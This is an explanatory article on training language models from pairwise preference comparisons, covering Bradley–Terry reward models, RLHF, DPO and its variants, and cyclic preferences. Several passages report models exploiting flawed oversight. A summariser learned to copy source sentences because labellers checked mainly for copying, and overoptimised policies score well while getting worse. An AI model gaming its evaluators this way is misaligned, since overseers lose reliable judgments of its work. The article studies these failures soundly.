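# Alignment by pairwise comparison of model outputs, and its reliability on hard tasks

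## Judging which of two outputs is better

Alignment is the work of getting an AI system to behave as people intend. For language models, much of this work comes after a first stage of training in which the model learns to predict text. Developers then have to convey what a good answer is. Few people can write that down as a formula, so developers often use pairwise comparison, in which somebody looks at two of the model's outputs for the same task and says which is better. Developers collect thousands of these judgments and use them to train the model towards the kind of output judged better.

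The method depends on people choosing the better output often enough. This is fairly easy for two-line summaries of a news story, but a person may have no way to tell which of two long programs or new mathematical proofs is better. It is then unclear what the model learns from their choice.

### The formal frame

A task $x$ is whatever someone asks of the model. An output $y$ is what the model produces in response, such as an answer, a program, a proof or a record of actions. A criterion is the standard by which one output is better than another, such as correctness or helpfulness. The ground truth about two outputs $y_1$ and $y_2$ for the same task is their order under the criterion, whether or not anyone can tell what it is. The margin is how much better one output is than the other.

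A comparison is an overseer's statement that one of two outputs better meets the criterion. The overseer can be a person, a model, or a person with a model's help. Comparison accuracy is the share of pairs on which the overseer's choice agrees with ground truth, so random choices average 50%.

Suppose the task is to write a program that counts the days between two dates, and the criterion is correctness. Program A is short and tidy, but it treats every fourth year as a leap year. Program B is longer and harder to read, but it handles century years correctly (2000 was a leap year, but 1900 was not and 2100 will not be). The two programs give identical answers for any interval between March 1900 and February 2100, but A is off by a day for an interval from 1890 to 1915, so B is better by ground truth. An overseer who tries both programs on a dozen recent dates sees no difference in the results,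 notices that A reads better, and wrongly picks A, as will a second overseer with the same habits.

The trained model has an ordering of its own. Li (2026), in *Pairwise Reference Alignment as a Model-Level Ordinal Observable*, gives a clean way to write it down. Let $S_M(x,y)$ be any number that a model $M$ attaches to an output. It might come from a separate scoring model, or it might be the probability that $M$ would write that output itself. Model $M$ ranks $y_1$ above $y_2$ when $S_M(x,y_1) > S_M(x,y_2)$. Now take a reference, which is a source of pairs in which somebody or something has already marked one output as preferred ($y^+$) and the other as rejected ($y^-$). The model's agreement with the reference is

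$$A_M = \mathbb{P}\left[S_M(x,y^+) > S_M(x,y^-)\right],$$

the chance that the model ranks a randomly drawn pair the way the reference does. A value of 1 is perfect agreement, 0.5 is chance, and anything lower means that the model leans towards the rejected outputs.

In these terms, a model is aligned if it ranks outputs in the same order as the criterion does. Developers also want the model to produce outputs that the criterion ranks highly. Agreeing with the criterion's ranking does not guarantee this, because a model might rank B above A whenever it is shown both programs and still write A when asked for a program.

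Alignment defined this way is, in Li's words, "always relative to the specified reference pair distribution". It measures a model's agreement with a particular reference on a particular mix of tasks, so the number changes with the mix. Li scored eight openly available Qwen2.5 models on 5,120 pairs from RewardBench, a public collection of preference pairs, using the average log-probability each model assigned to the words of a response. Agreement ranged from 61.5% for the smallest model to 77.1% for the largest instruction-trained model, and was high on pairs about code and lower on those about refusals and safety. This is a short note by one independent researcher, covering one model family and one benchmark, and Li concedes that the probability of writing a response is a crude stand-in for judging it better. The point about the definition doesn't depend on these results.

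By a standard bound, $K \ge \frac{1}{2\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{2}{\delta}$ independently drawn pairs suffice to estimate $A_M$ to within $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. For an error of five percentage points at 95% confidence, 738 pairs are enough. But $A_M$ measures agreement with the reference, which is usually a record of somebody's comparisons. If the people who made those comparisons all favoured program A, a model that favours A is scored as correct even if A is worse, and collecting more pairs won't fix this.

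Suppose an overseer agrees with ground truth on 80% of pairs, and a model agrees with the overseer on 90%. The model's agreement with ground truth can then range from 70%, if it departs from the overseer only where the overseer was right, to 90%, if it departs only where the overseer was wrong. Weak-to-strong generalisation is the proposal to train a strong model on a weaker overseer's labels in the hope that the model will exceed the overseer and come close to the upper figure.

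### From handwriting to language models

The idea is much older than AI. Thurstone, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* (1927), wanted to measure qualities for which there is no ruler, such as the excellence of a specimen of handwriting. His first requirement was a specification of what the judges are to compare, which is the criterion under another name. He then observed that one judge, faced with the same two specimens on different occasions, doesn't always choose the same one, and he turned this inconsistency into a measuring device. If one specimen wins nearly every time, the two lie far apart on the scale of excellence; if it wins 55% of the time, they lie close together. In the simplest version of the law,

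$$S_1 - S_2 = 1.4142\,x_{12},$$

where $S_1$ and $S_2$ are the positions of the two specimens, $x_{12}$ is the number of standard deviations on a normal curve that corresponds to the proportion of wins, and the unit is the spread in a judge's impressions of a single specimen. A specimen that wins 84% of the time has an $x_{12}$ of about 1, and so sits about 1.4 units higher.

Looking back on this work in *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone described the law as "entirely independent of any physical measurement" and its unit as "frankly subjective". This seems right for handwriting, which probably has no excellence beyond what competent readers see in it. But the calendar determines which of the two date programs is correct, and a thousand overseers who mostly favour A would produce an internally consistent scale with the wrong program on top. Alignment training needs judgments that match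 something outside the judges, in addition to the consistency that Thurstone's method requires.

Ninety years later, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, scaled comparisons up to modern neural networks. A person watched two clips of a simulated robot or an Atari game, each one or two seconds long, and said which was better. One network, the reward model, learned to score clips so that the scores predicted these choices, under the Bradley–Terry assumption that the chance of preferring one clip depends only on the difference between the two scores. A second network, the policy, learned to act in ways that the reward model scored highly. The method was attractive because a person can recognise a good backflip without being able to perform one or write a reward function for it. With 900 comparisons, collected in under an hour, a simulated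 hopping robot learned to do consecutive backflips and land upright.

Researchers applied the recipe to language models within a few years. Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, used it on a version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. They asked labellers for the best of four outputs instead of the better of two, to get more use out of each reading of a prompt. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, used pairs of replies to train conversational assistants at Anthropic. *Constitutional AI* (2022) later kept human comparisons for helpfulness but used a model's comparisons for harmlessness. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) dropped the separate reward model and trained the language model directly on the pairs. In both methods, the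 basic unit of data is still a task, two outputs and a judgement of which is better.

### Changing the criterion

Thurstone's insistence on naming the quality first matters a good deal in practice, because the overseer follows the same procedure whatever the quality, but the target changes. If the criterion is readability, date program A beats B. If it is helpfulness to somebody working out how long an invoice has gone unpaid, A may well win again, since its flaw can't affect them. B wins if the criterion is helpfulness to somebody compiling a family tree. The two are probably tied on harmlessness.

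Bai and colleagues collected separate comparisons for helpfulness and harmfulness. Crowdworkers talked with a model and saw two possible replies at each step. Those on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest reply. Those on the other task tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and chose the more harmful reply, and the developers then reversed this ranking for training. The workers mostly decided for themselves what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. A preference model (the researchers' name for a reward model) trained mainly on one of the two sets did much worse than chance on the other. So the two criteria rank many pairs in opposite ways, and a model can be well aligned with one while being reliably wrong about the other. Training on a mixture of the two sets largely resolved the conflict, and did so more easily in larger models.

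Ziegler and colleagues changed even less between tasks. For one they told labellers to pick the most "positive and happy" continuation of a passage of fiction, and for another the most "vividly descriptive"; each instruction came with some example comparisons. About 5,000 labels per task were enough for labellers to prefer the trained model to the untrained one in 88% of cases for the first criterion and 86% for the second. The same project showed by accident that the training procedure could not detect a reversed objective. A coding error flipped the sign of the reward, along with the sign of the penalty that keeps the text natural. Because the instructions said to treat sexually explicit continuations as strongly negative, the model soon wrote nothing else, in fluent prose, while the researchers slept.

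Asking raters about one criterion at a time also helps, even when the task isn't hard. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), raters agreed with each other on 69.00% of pairs when judging helpfulness alone and 66.53% when judging safety alone, compared with 61.65% when making a single combined judgment. The gain is moderate, and agreement is weaker evidence than accuracy because raters can agree on the worse output.

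### When experts cannot tell the two apart

OpenAI popularised the word "superalignment" for the problem of aligning systems more capable than people. Huang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models*, define it as designing algorithms that learn, at scale, from noisy labels for single outputs or pairs of outputs. They point out that ordinary alignment training relies on an often overlooked assumption that the preference data are perfect and a perfect reward function can be learned from them. They expect this assumption to fail because tasks will become too complex for even experts to annotate reliably, and because models will become so capable that experts can't find the flaws in a response or reliably tell which of two responses is better.

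This definition is useful because it identifies exactly where the ordinary method fails. However, "noisy" may understate the problem with the overseer's judgments, since it suggests random error, which averages out over many judgments. The overseers who prefer date program A make a systematic error, so collecting more of their comparisons only makes the wrong answer look more certain.

In *Research Superalignment Should Advance Now with Alternating Competence and Conformity Optimization*, Kim, Yi and colleagues (2025) prefer a definition that doesn't start from labels. They distinguish a model's capacity, the knowledge and skill it has, from its capability, how well it actually performs. They define superalignment as closing the gap between the two in a model whose capacity far exceeds any human's, without altering that capacity. Both papers are position papers, and their definitions are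 more similar than they seem, since Kim and colleagues also see the key difficulty as supplying reliable supervision for tasks beyond human reach.

Their notation isolates what a comparison demands of an overseer. Write $U$ for the true value of an output (the "golden" utility, in their phrase) and $\hat{U}$ for the human's estimate of it. Scoring a single output requires $\hat{U}(y)$ to be close to $U(y)$. Comparing two requires only that the difference come out about right:

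$$\left|\left[\hat{U}(y_1)-\hat{U}(y_2)\right]-\left[U(y_1)-U(y_2)\right]\right| < \epsilon.$$

Kim and colleagues call relative judgment much more reliable because an overseer who overrates both outputs by the same amount still ranks them correctly. This argument holds for errors that the two outputs share, but it doesn't help with the date programs. Only A has a hidden flaw, so the overseer overrates A alone, and no equal error on B offsets this. And if the true margin is smaller than $\epsilon$, an overseer can satisfy the condition and still choose the wrong output.

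### The argument in five premises

The case for training on comparisons is an argument, though developers seldom set it out as one. It runs as follows.

1. **The criterion orders the outputs.** This is false if, for many of the pairs that matter, neither output is better and they aren't equally good either, or if people who apply the criterion in good faith mean different orders by it.
2. **The overseer's comparisons track that order.** This is false if the overseer chooses the worse output about as often as the better one, or chooses it dependably on some kind of pair.
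3. **The comparisons combine into a usable rule.** This is false if the verdicts conflict so badly that no way of scoring the outputs fits them, or if the scoring that does fit them misstates what the overseers prefer.
4. **The rule holds for tasks and outputs that nobody compared.** This is false if the rule has latched on to a feature that went along with quality in the compared pairs and parts company with it elsewhere.
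5. **Training a model to win under the rule does not spoil the comparisons.** This is false if training moves the model towards outputs on which the overseer errs more than before.

If all five premises hold, at least approximately, a model trained on comparisons will produce outputs that are good by the criterion, including on tasks outside the training set. If any premise fails, the conclusion may still be true, but the argument no longer supports it.

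The early experiments gave some reason to doubt several of these premises. Christiano and colleagues made premise 1 exact by saying that a reward function "generates" a person's preferences if the person prefers whichever of two clips has the higher total reward. Their overseers could also call two clips equally good or say they couldn't compare them. The researchers left the incomparable pairs out of the training data, which is sensible for training a reward model, but data filtered this way can't show how often the premise fails. Thurstone had a related worry about pooling many judges, which he thought was safe only if no group of them had an odd bias about some feature of the specimens.

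Premise 2 is hard to test in general because the test requires ground truth, but games and simulated robots provide it. Christiano and colleagues trained some agents on human comparisons and others on error-free comparisons computed from the task's true reward. In the robot tasks, human labels ranged from half as efficient as the perfect ones to equally efficient, and in one task they did better, apparently because the instructions to the overseers included a useful hint about standing upright. In most of the Atari games, human labels did about as well as perfect ones or slightly worse, often matching the results of 40% fewer perfect labels. The exception was Qbert, where the agent trained on human labels never got past the first level. The researchers suggest that short clips of that game can be confusing and hard to evaluate. The game was no harder to score than the others, but it was harder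 for a person to judge from two seconds of film, which is a small case of the general problem.

The last two premises are easy to confuse because both fail once the model has moved away from the outputs that people first compared. They differ in whether new comparisons would help. When Christiano and colleagues collected all their comparisons at the start of training, an agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score any, and repeated the same volley indefinitely. The labels in that test were correct because they came from the game's true score, but the rule didn't extend to situations that the early comparisons hadn't covered. This is a failure of premise 4, and gathering comparisons throughout training prevented this kind of failure.

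In the summarisation experiment of Ziegler and colleagues, fresh comparisons did not correct a flaw in how labellers judged. The researchers collected 60,000 labels and kept collecting as the model changed, but the resulting model mostly copied whole sentences from the source text: 71% of its sentences on Reddit posts, and 98% on news articles. Labellers preferred its summaries to human-written ones for 96% of the posts and 84% of the articles. The copies were accurate in 55 of 60 cases that the researchers checked by hand, far more than the summaries of models that paraphrased. But labellers also preferred the first three sentences of the source to the human-written summary, for 97% of the posts and 89% of the articles, and the researchers concluded that what the labellers evaluated did not match the quality the researchers wanted. Labellers could work fast by checking mainly whether sentences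 were copied. The comparisons were flawed from the outset, which was a failure of premise 2, and training then produced more and more of the outputs that benefited from the flaw. The win rates could not reveal this, since they came from the same pool of labellers. Ziegler and colleagues call such evaluation "perilous", because training a model on a group's judgments rewards the model for exploiting quirks in how that group judges.

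## From pairwise judgments to a trained model

To turn comparisons into a trained model, developers usually sample outputs for a large set of tasks, ask an overseer to compare the outputs in pairs, fit a reward model to the choices, and train the policy to produce outputs that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) merges the last two steps.

### Sampling and comparing outputs

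The outputs normally come from the policy itself or a closely related model, since these are the outputs that training will change. In his textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) calls such pairs "on-policy" and reports that they tend to work better than pairs pooled from unrelated models. A developer who trains in several rounds therefore needs fresh comparisons for each round. This is expensive, and Lambert gives the example of a small contract with a data supplier that costs about $500,000.

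An overseer can rank more than two outputs at a time. For InstructGPT, the OpenAI model that preceded ChatGPT, labellers ranked between four and nine outputs per task. A ranking of $K$ outputs contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, so nine outputs yield 36. Because each output appears in several pairs, the reward model overfitted when the researchers shuffled the pairs into the data as if they were unrelated. The researchers fixed this by processing all the pairs from one task together and averaging over them.

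Many developers also ask how strongly the overseer prefers one output, but few use the answer. Bai and colleagues collected preferences on an eight-point scale, then kept only which output was preferred. For Llama 2, Meta required a wider gap between the two outputs' scores when the preference was stronger, but dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing the benefit shrink at larger scale. So a training example is usually just a task $x$, a chosen output $y_c$ and a rejected output $y_r$.

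### Fitting the reward model

A reward model $r$ reads a task and one output and returns a single number. Developers usually build it from a language model by adding a small final layer that produces this number once the model has read the whole output. The Bradley–Terry model, published in 1952, connects the scores to the overseer's choices. It gives the probability that an overseer prefers output $A$ to output $B$ as

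$$P(A \succ B \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,A)}}{e^{r(x,A)} + e^{r(x,B)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,A) - r(x,B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by $e^{r(x,A)}$ gives the second form. Equal scores give each output a 50% chance of being preferred, and the difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds. Chess ratings use the same formula with different units.

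Suppose three summaries of an article have scores of 2, 1 and 0. The model predicts that overseers prefer the first to the second 73% of the time, the second to the third 73% of the time, and the first to the third 88% of the time. The odds in the first two comparisons, about 2.72 to 1 each, multiply to give odds of about 7.39 to 1 in the third.

In practice the choices are known and the scores aren't. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole data set is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. The best scores are the ones that make this product as large as possible. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and reversing the sign turns the maximum into a minimum, which gives the standard loss:

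$$\mathcal{L}(r) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_c,y_r)}\Big[\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)\Big].$$

If the reward model scores the chosen output 1 point higher than the rejected one, the loss on that pair is 0.31. If it scores the chosen output 1 point lower, the loss is 1.31. Each training step pushes the chosen score up and the rejected score down, in proportion to the probability the model gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 in the first case and 0.73 in the second.

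When many overseers judge the same pair, these pushes balance once the predicted rate matches the observed one, so the fitted difference in scores depends on how often the overseers chose each output. If four out of five wrongly chose date program A, a perfectly fitted reward model scores A about 1.39 higher than B. If all of them chose A, no finite difference would be large enough, and the loss would keep pushing the two scores apart. Developers usually make only one pass through the comparisons to limit overfitting.

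### What the scores leave open

Add any number $c(x)$ to the score of every output for one task, and the predictions stay the same:

$$\big[r(x,A) + c(x)\big] - \big[r(x,B) + c(x)\big] = r(x,A) - r(x,B).$$

The three summaries could also have scores of 102, 101 and 100, or of −8, −9 and −10. The constant added to all the scores can differ from task to task. Statisticians call such scores not identifiable, because many sets of them fit the data equally well. *Direct Preference Optimization* treats reward functions that differ only by such a constant as equivalent, and notes that any guarantee about the fitted scores needs an extra constraint to choose among them. Setting the average score for each task to zero would be enough, but this convention adds no information about quality.

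Comparisons therefore show which output is better, but not whether either is good enough. Three excellent proofs and three worthless ones can get identical scores. Lambert points out that the chosen output in a pair is often incorrect, and that a model can still learn from a well-labelled pair in which both outputs are wrong. This is convenient for training, but it means that a high score doesn't show that an output is good enough.

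The same gap makes it risky to compare scores between tasks. In rejection sampling, a simple alternative to reinforcement learning, developers generate many outputs, keep those with the highest scores and train the policy to imitate them. Lambert gives an example with five tasks and four outputs for each. Keeping the best output for each task is safe because it uses only score differences within a task. The example's other option, keeping the five highest scores overall, selects two outputs from the third task and none from the fifth. Adding 0.6 to all four scores for the fifth task would change no predicted comparison, but all four of its outputs would then be among the top five. A real reward model ends up with some constant for each task, which may be sensible, but the comparisons didn't determine it.

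To determine the level, developers need a different kind of data. They could compare each output with one that everybody accepts as barely adequate, or label outputs individually, as they do for an outcome reward model, which predicts the probability that a solution is correct. Adding a constant to that model's scores would change its predictions, so the labels determine the level. But if developers pair each correct solution with an incorrect one from the same labelled data and fit a Bradley–Terry model to the pairs, the level is again undetermined.

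### Training the policy

The policy $\pi$ starts as a copy of a model that can already follow instructions. Call this starting model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. Training then looks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average score of the policy's outputs. The second is a penalty for moving away from the starting model. $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the policy's outputs. It is zero when the two models behave identically and grows as the policy produces more outputs that the starting model would rarely write. The coefficient $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty. Developers want the penalty because the reward model only approximates what they care about. Training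 a policy too far towards higher scores makes it worse by the real criterion, a problem known as overoptimisation.

A reinforcement learning algorithm approaches this maximum in small steps. The policy generates outputs for a batch of tasks, the reward model scores them, and the algorithm raises the probability of outputs that scored higher than expected and lowers the probability of the rest. For InstructGPT, OpenAI used about 33,000 tasks to fit the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy.

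The objective also has an exact solution. For a single task, it equals

$$-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*\big) + \beta\log Z(x), \qquad \pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ is the number that makes the probabilities add up to one. The policy can't affect $Z(x)$, and the divergence is smallest, at zero, when $\pi = \pi^*$. So the best policy is the starting model with each output's probability multiplied by $e^{r/\beta}$ and then rescaled.

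Suppose the starting model writes each of the three summaries a third of the time. With $\beta = 1$, the best policy writes them 67%, 24% and 9% of the time. With $\beta = 0.5$, the first summary rises to 87% and the third falls below 2%. Adding a constant to all three scores multiplies every weight by the same factor, which the rescaling removes. Training therefore does not require anyone to know whether any of the summaries is acceptable. If all three are bad, the policy mostly writes the least bad one.

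### Direct preference optimization

DPO starts from this exact solution and solves it for the score:

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log \rho^*(x,y) + \beta\log Z(x).$$

Here $\rho^*(x,y)$ is the probability that the best policy gives to an output, divided by the probability that the starting model gives to it. Computing $Z(x)$ would mean summing over every possible output, which is hopeless. But $Z(x)$ depends only on the task, so it is exactly the kind of constant that cancels when one score is subtracted from another. Substituting the expression into the Bradley–Terry loss gives

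$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\pi) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

The policy's probabilities, measured against those of the starting model, serve as the score, and ordinary gradient descent on the recorded pairs trains the policy. With $\beta = 0.1$, the policy implies a 73% preference for the chosen output once it has raised that output's probability, relative to the rejected one, by a factor of about 22,000. For an output of 500 words, this means raising the probability of each word by only about 2%.

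The derivation assumes that overseers' choices follow the Bradley–Terry model for some set of scores, that the starting model gives every output a nonzero probability, and that the policy is flexible enough to become $\pi^*$. It also requires enough comparisons, covering the relevant outputs, for the loss to identify the right policy. Under these conditions, DPO and the four-step procedure have the same optimum. With limited data, they can produce different policies, because reinforcement learning scores each new output the policy generates, while standard DPO trains only on the recorded pairs.

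One known weakness of DPO is that its loss depends only on a gap. If training halves the probability of the chosen output and cuts that of the rejected output to a tenth, the gap widens and the loss falls, even though the policy is now less likely to write either output. The lost probability may go to outputs that nobody compared. Lambert says that training often lowers both probabilities, that the practical effect isn't well understood, and that this may be one reason why reinforcement learning does slightly better in several controlled studies. DPO remains popular because it is simple and the choice of data tends to matter more than the choice of algorithm. *Direct Preference Optimization* tested the method only on models of up to 6 billion parameters, but developers have since used it or its variants on much larger models, including Nvidia's Nemotron-4 340B.

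Other variants relax the Bradley–Terry assumption. One is identity preference optimization (IPO), which Afzali, Jeon and Brbić (2026) consider alongside DPO in *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger*. IPO replaces the logarithm with a squared error that moves the gap towards a fixed target. When every overseer agrees on a pair, IPO stops widening the gap once it reaches the target, whereas DPO would keep widening it indefinitely.

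### What a single score takes for granted

Premise 3 in the argument for comparisons was that they combine into a usable rule. When that rule assigns each output a score, the premise requires three further assumptions.

The score form assumes that preferences fit on one scale. RLHF Book's *Lecture 8*, from the course that accompanies Lambert's book, describes preferences as having many dimensions "squashed into one number". Suppose overseers prefer the first summary to the second 73% of the time, the second to the third 73% of the time, and the first to the third also 73% of the time. The majority choices give a consistent order, but the first two percentages would require the third to be 88% under the formula. With equal numbers of comparisons, the best-fitting scores predict 66%, 66% and 80%, so all three predictions are wrong. Preferences that run in a circle would be a bigger problem,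 since no scores could reproduce even the majority choices.

The Bradley–Terry model also assumes that the noise in a judgment doesn't depend on which outputs are compared, so the same difference in score should always produce the same split of choices. This seems doubtful, because some differences are easier to see than others. Suppose overseers compare a correct proof with a copy that has one sign changed. Seeing the two side by side, they spot the error and choose the correct proof 95% of the time. When they compare the correct proof with a different proof that has a subtle gap, they choose correctly only 60% of the time. The model then predicts that they will prefer the proof with the gap to the copy with the sign error 93% of the time, though both proofs are invalid. The fitted score mixes up how bad a flaw is with how easily overseers notice it.

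Some training methods allow for wrong labels but keep a version of this assumption. Robust DPO supposes that a fraction $\epsilon$ of all labels are flipped at random. In the form given by Afzali and colleagues, the loss on one pair is

$$-\frac{1-\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\log\sigma(\beta\Delta) + \frac{\epsilon}{1-2\epsilon}\log\sigma(-\beta\Delta),$$

where $\Delta$ is the gap between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss. The second term offsets the average effect of the flipped labels, so the expected loss equals the loss on clean data. This works if every pair has the same chance of a flip. It can't correct overseers who are reliable on most programs and dependably wrong about those with a hidden flaw in century years, because a single $\epsilon$ says nothing about where the errors lie.

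Afzali and colleagues handle unreliable labels differently. They fit a small language model to human comparisons with the Bradley–Terry loss, use it to label further pairs, and weight each new pair by $2(\sigma(d) - 0.5)$, where $d$ is the difference between its two scores. A pair with equal scores gets no weight, and a difference of 2 gets a weight of 0.76. Policies trained this way, with human labels on 30% of the pairs, did better than policies trained with human labels on all of them. This evidence is only suggestive, because it comes from single runs and another reward model scored the results. The weighting should help with random error, where more confident labels are probably more accurate. But a systematic error can also produce a large difference in scores, as it did for date program A, and this method would give such a pair more weight.

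Finally, the score form needs enough overlap between pairs. If overseers compare the first output only with the second, and the third only with the fourth, their choices don't show how the outputs in one pair rank against those in the other. A sports league avoids this problem because every team is linked to every other through some chain of opponents. Preference data for language models are much sparser. With two outputs per task, each output typically appears in only one comparison. The network connects these comparisons by learning that certain features tend to win and applying this to new outputs. The score of an unfamiliar output therefore depends much more on how the network generalises, which is the subject of premise 4, than on the statistical theory behind Bradley–Terry.

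### Models that judge both outputs at once

Instead of scoring outputs separately, a model can read the task and both outputs together and return the probability that the first is better, $f(x, y_1, y_2)$. The Bradley–Terry model is the special case in which $f$ equals $\sigma(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2))$ for some score $r$. Without this restriction, $f$ can give 73% for all three pairs of summaries, or treat the sign error differently depending on the other output in the pair.

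The most familiar example is a general-purpose language model prompted to act as a judge model. Lambert reproduces an influential prompt from MT-Bench, a test of chat models. It gives the judge a user's question and two answers, and asks for a short explanation followed by a verdict of A, B or a tie. It also instructs the judge to ignore the order of the answers. Order can still affect the judgment because nothing in the form of $f$ makes the two orders agree. For example, a judge might give A a 70% chance when A comes first and give B a 55% chance when B comes first. Averaging over both orders gives A 57.5% and removes the inconsistency, but requires running the judge twice.

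A reward model can score 64 outputs in 64 runs, but a model that compares two outputs at a time has 2,016 pairs to compare. A knockout tournament needs only 63 comparisons, but its winner can depend on how the outputs are paired unless the preferences are consistent. Pairwise comparison also complicates training a policy, because reinforcement learning needs a number for each output. A developer can use the output's average win rate against a set of alternatives, but that number depends on which alternatives are in the set.

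The best policy can still be defined without scores. *Direct Preference Optimization* mentions a standard definition from earlier theory, the von Neumann winner, a policy whose average win rate against any other policy is at least half. Such a policy may have to mix several kinds of output when no single kind beats all the others. Huang and colleagues note that some successors of DPO similarly replace the score of a single output with a pairwise preference function.

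Greater freedom doesn't guarantee better judgments. Lambert reports that language models acting as judges, including some trained for that role, tend to do worse than conventional reward models on reward-model benchmarks. Even a joint model doesn't measure whether either output is good enough.

### Comparisons in current training

In 2022, comparisons were central to training. InstructGPT's training began with about 10,000 examples of good answers, and most of the further improvement came from comparisons. Lambert, whose September 2026 edition covers the training methods published since then, calls training on comparisons "just one piece" of a longer process. He says its main role is in shaping style and subtle preferences that are hard to quantify.

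Where a program can check an answer, developers increasingly use the check as the reward. An output earns a point if its final answer matches the known one or its code passes the tests. Tülu 3, an open model from late 2024, still used far more comparisons than checks. It was trained on about a million preference pairs, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning on roughly 10,000 tasks with checkable answers. By contrast, most of the reinforcement learning for DeepSeek R1 in 2025 used checkable reasoning problems. The last stage added reward models trained on preferences, alongside further checkable problems, to refine the model's general behaviour.

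In several recipes from 2026, developers use extensive reinforcement learning to train separate specialists in areas such as coding. They then train one final model to imitate all the specialists on outputs that the final model generates. Lambert counts nine specialists behind Kimi K3 and more than ten behind DeepSeek V4. The imitation step needs no pairwise comparisons, although developers may well have used some to train the specialists.

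Written rubrics are used for tasks that have no automatic check. A rubric lists what a good answer to one particular task should contain, and a judge model marks a single output against the list. Like a checkable reward, this grades each output separately, so every output can fail. It is hard to tell how far rubrics have replaced comparisons in the leading commercial models, because their developers don't publish full training recipes. Lambert says the balance between human and AI preference data in the latest models is also unknown.

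In most of the popular open data sets, a language model now decides which output won, and some data sets involve no judgment of the individual pair. For Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, both released in 2025, the developers took the chosen outputs from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters and the rejected ones from a smaller Qwen model with 0.6 billion, on the theory that a consistent difference in quality matters more than which models wrote the outputs. Other developers pair a correct solution with an incorrect one, or an answer that follows an instruction with one written without that instruction. These pairs can all go into the same DPO loss, but their labels come from an assumption about the two models or from an automatic check.

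Developers still train on pairs, but they depend much less on an overseer's comparison where they can write a reliable check. They rely more on comparisons for tasks where quality is hard to specify. Checks can also miss errors. For example, both date programs would pass a test suite that contains only recent dates.

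## Whether outputs have a single order

Premise 1 requires that the criterion put the outputs in a single order. Whether it does is least clear for the hard-to-specify tasks where developers most need comparisons. Preferences can be circular, people who apply the criterion in good faith can disagree, and two outputs can each be better in a different respect without either being better overall. These cases call for different remedies, even though the recorded choices can look much the same.

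### Preferences that run in a circle

Suppose overseers compare three replies to the same question and prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each 70% of the time. The Bradley–Terry model gives all three replies the same score, because it is fitted so that each reply's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches the observed one. Each reply wins 70% of the time against one rival and 30% against the other, which averages to the 50% that equal scores predict. Collecting more comparisons doesn't change this result. A policy trained on these scores keeps the starting model's mix of the three replies, as it would if overseers couldn't tell them apart.

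Two conditions from the study of choice describe how far a set of preferences is from this. Write $p_{AB}$ for the probability that an overseer prefers A to B, and suppose that $p_{AB}$ and $p_{BC}$ are both at least one half. Then

$$\text{weak stochastic transitivity: } p_{AC} \ge \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \text{strong stochastic transitivity: } p_{AC} \ge \max(p_{AB},\, p_{BC}).$$

The 70% cycle violates the weak condition, since $p_{AC}$ is only 30%. Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that scores can reproduce every majority choice if and only if the majorities contain no such cycle. If only the strong condition fails, the outputs still have a majority ranking, but no model that combines a score for each output with independent, identically distributed noise can produce the observed percentages. The three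 summaries with 73% for every pair satisfy the strong condition, yet no Bradley–Terry scores fit them. Xing (2026) gives the exact test for Bradley–Terry in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*: the log-odds must add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. Around the 70% cycle they add up to 2.54.

Pairwise choices can form a cycle without randomness. Suppose A is the most accurate reply, followed by B and then C. The order is B, C, A for clarity and C, A, B for brevity. An overseer who picks whichever reply wins on more of these qualities will choose A over B, B over C, and C over A every time. If the three orders belong to three people instead of three qualities, this is Condorcet's voting paradox, in which majority preferences form a cycle even though each person's ranking is consistent.

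### How often real comparisons contain cycles

Liu and colleagues show mathematically that if at least three labellers rank a set of responses partly at random, the probability of at least one cycle approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of responses grows. Cycles can still be rare in any one trio of responses. Three labellers who each rank three responses completely at random produce a cycle only 5.6% of the time. But 100 responses contain 161,700 trios, so at least one cycle is nearly certain.

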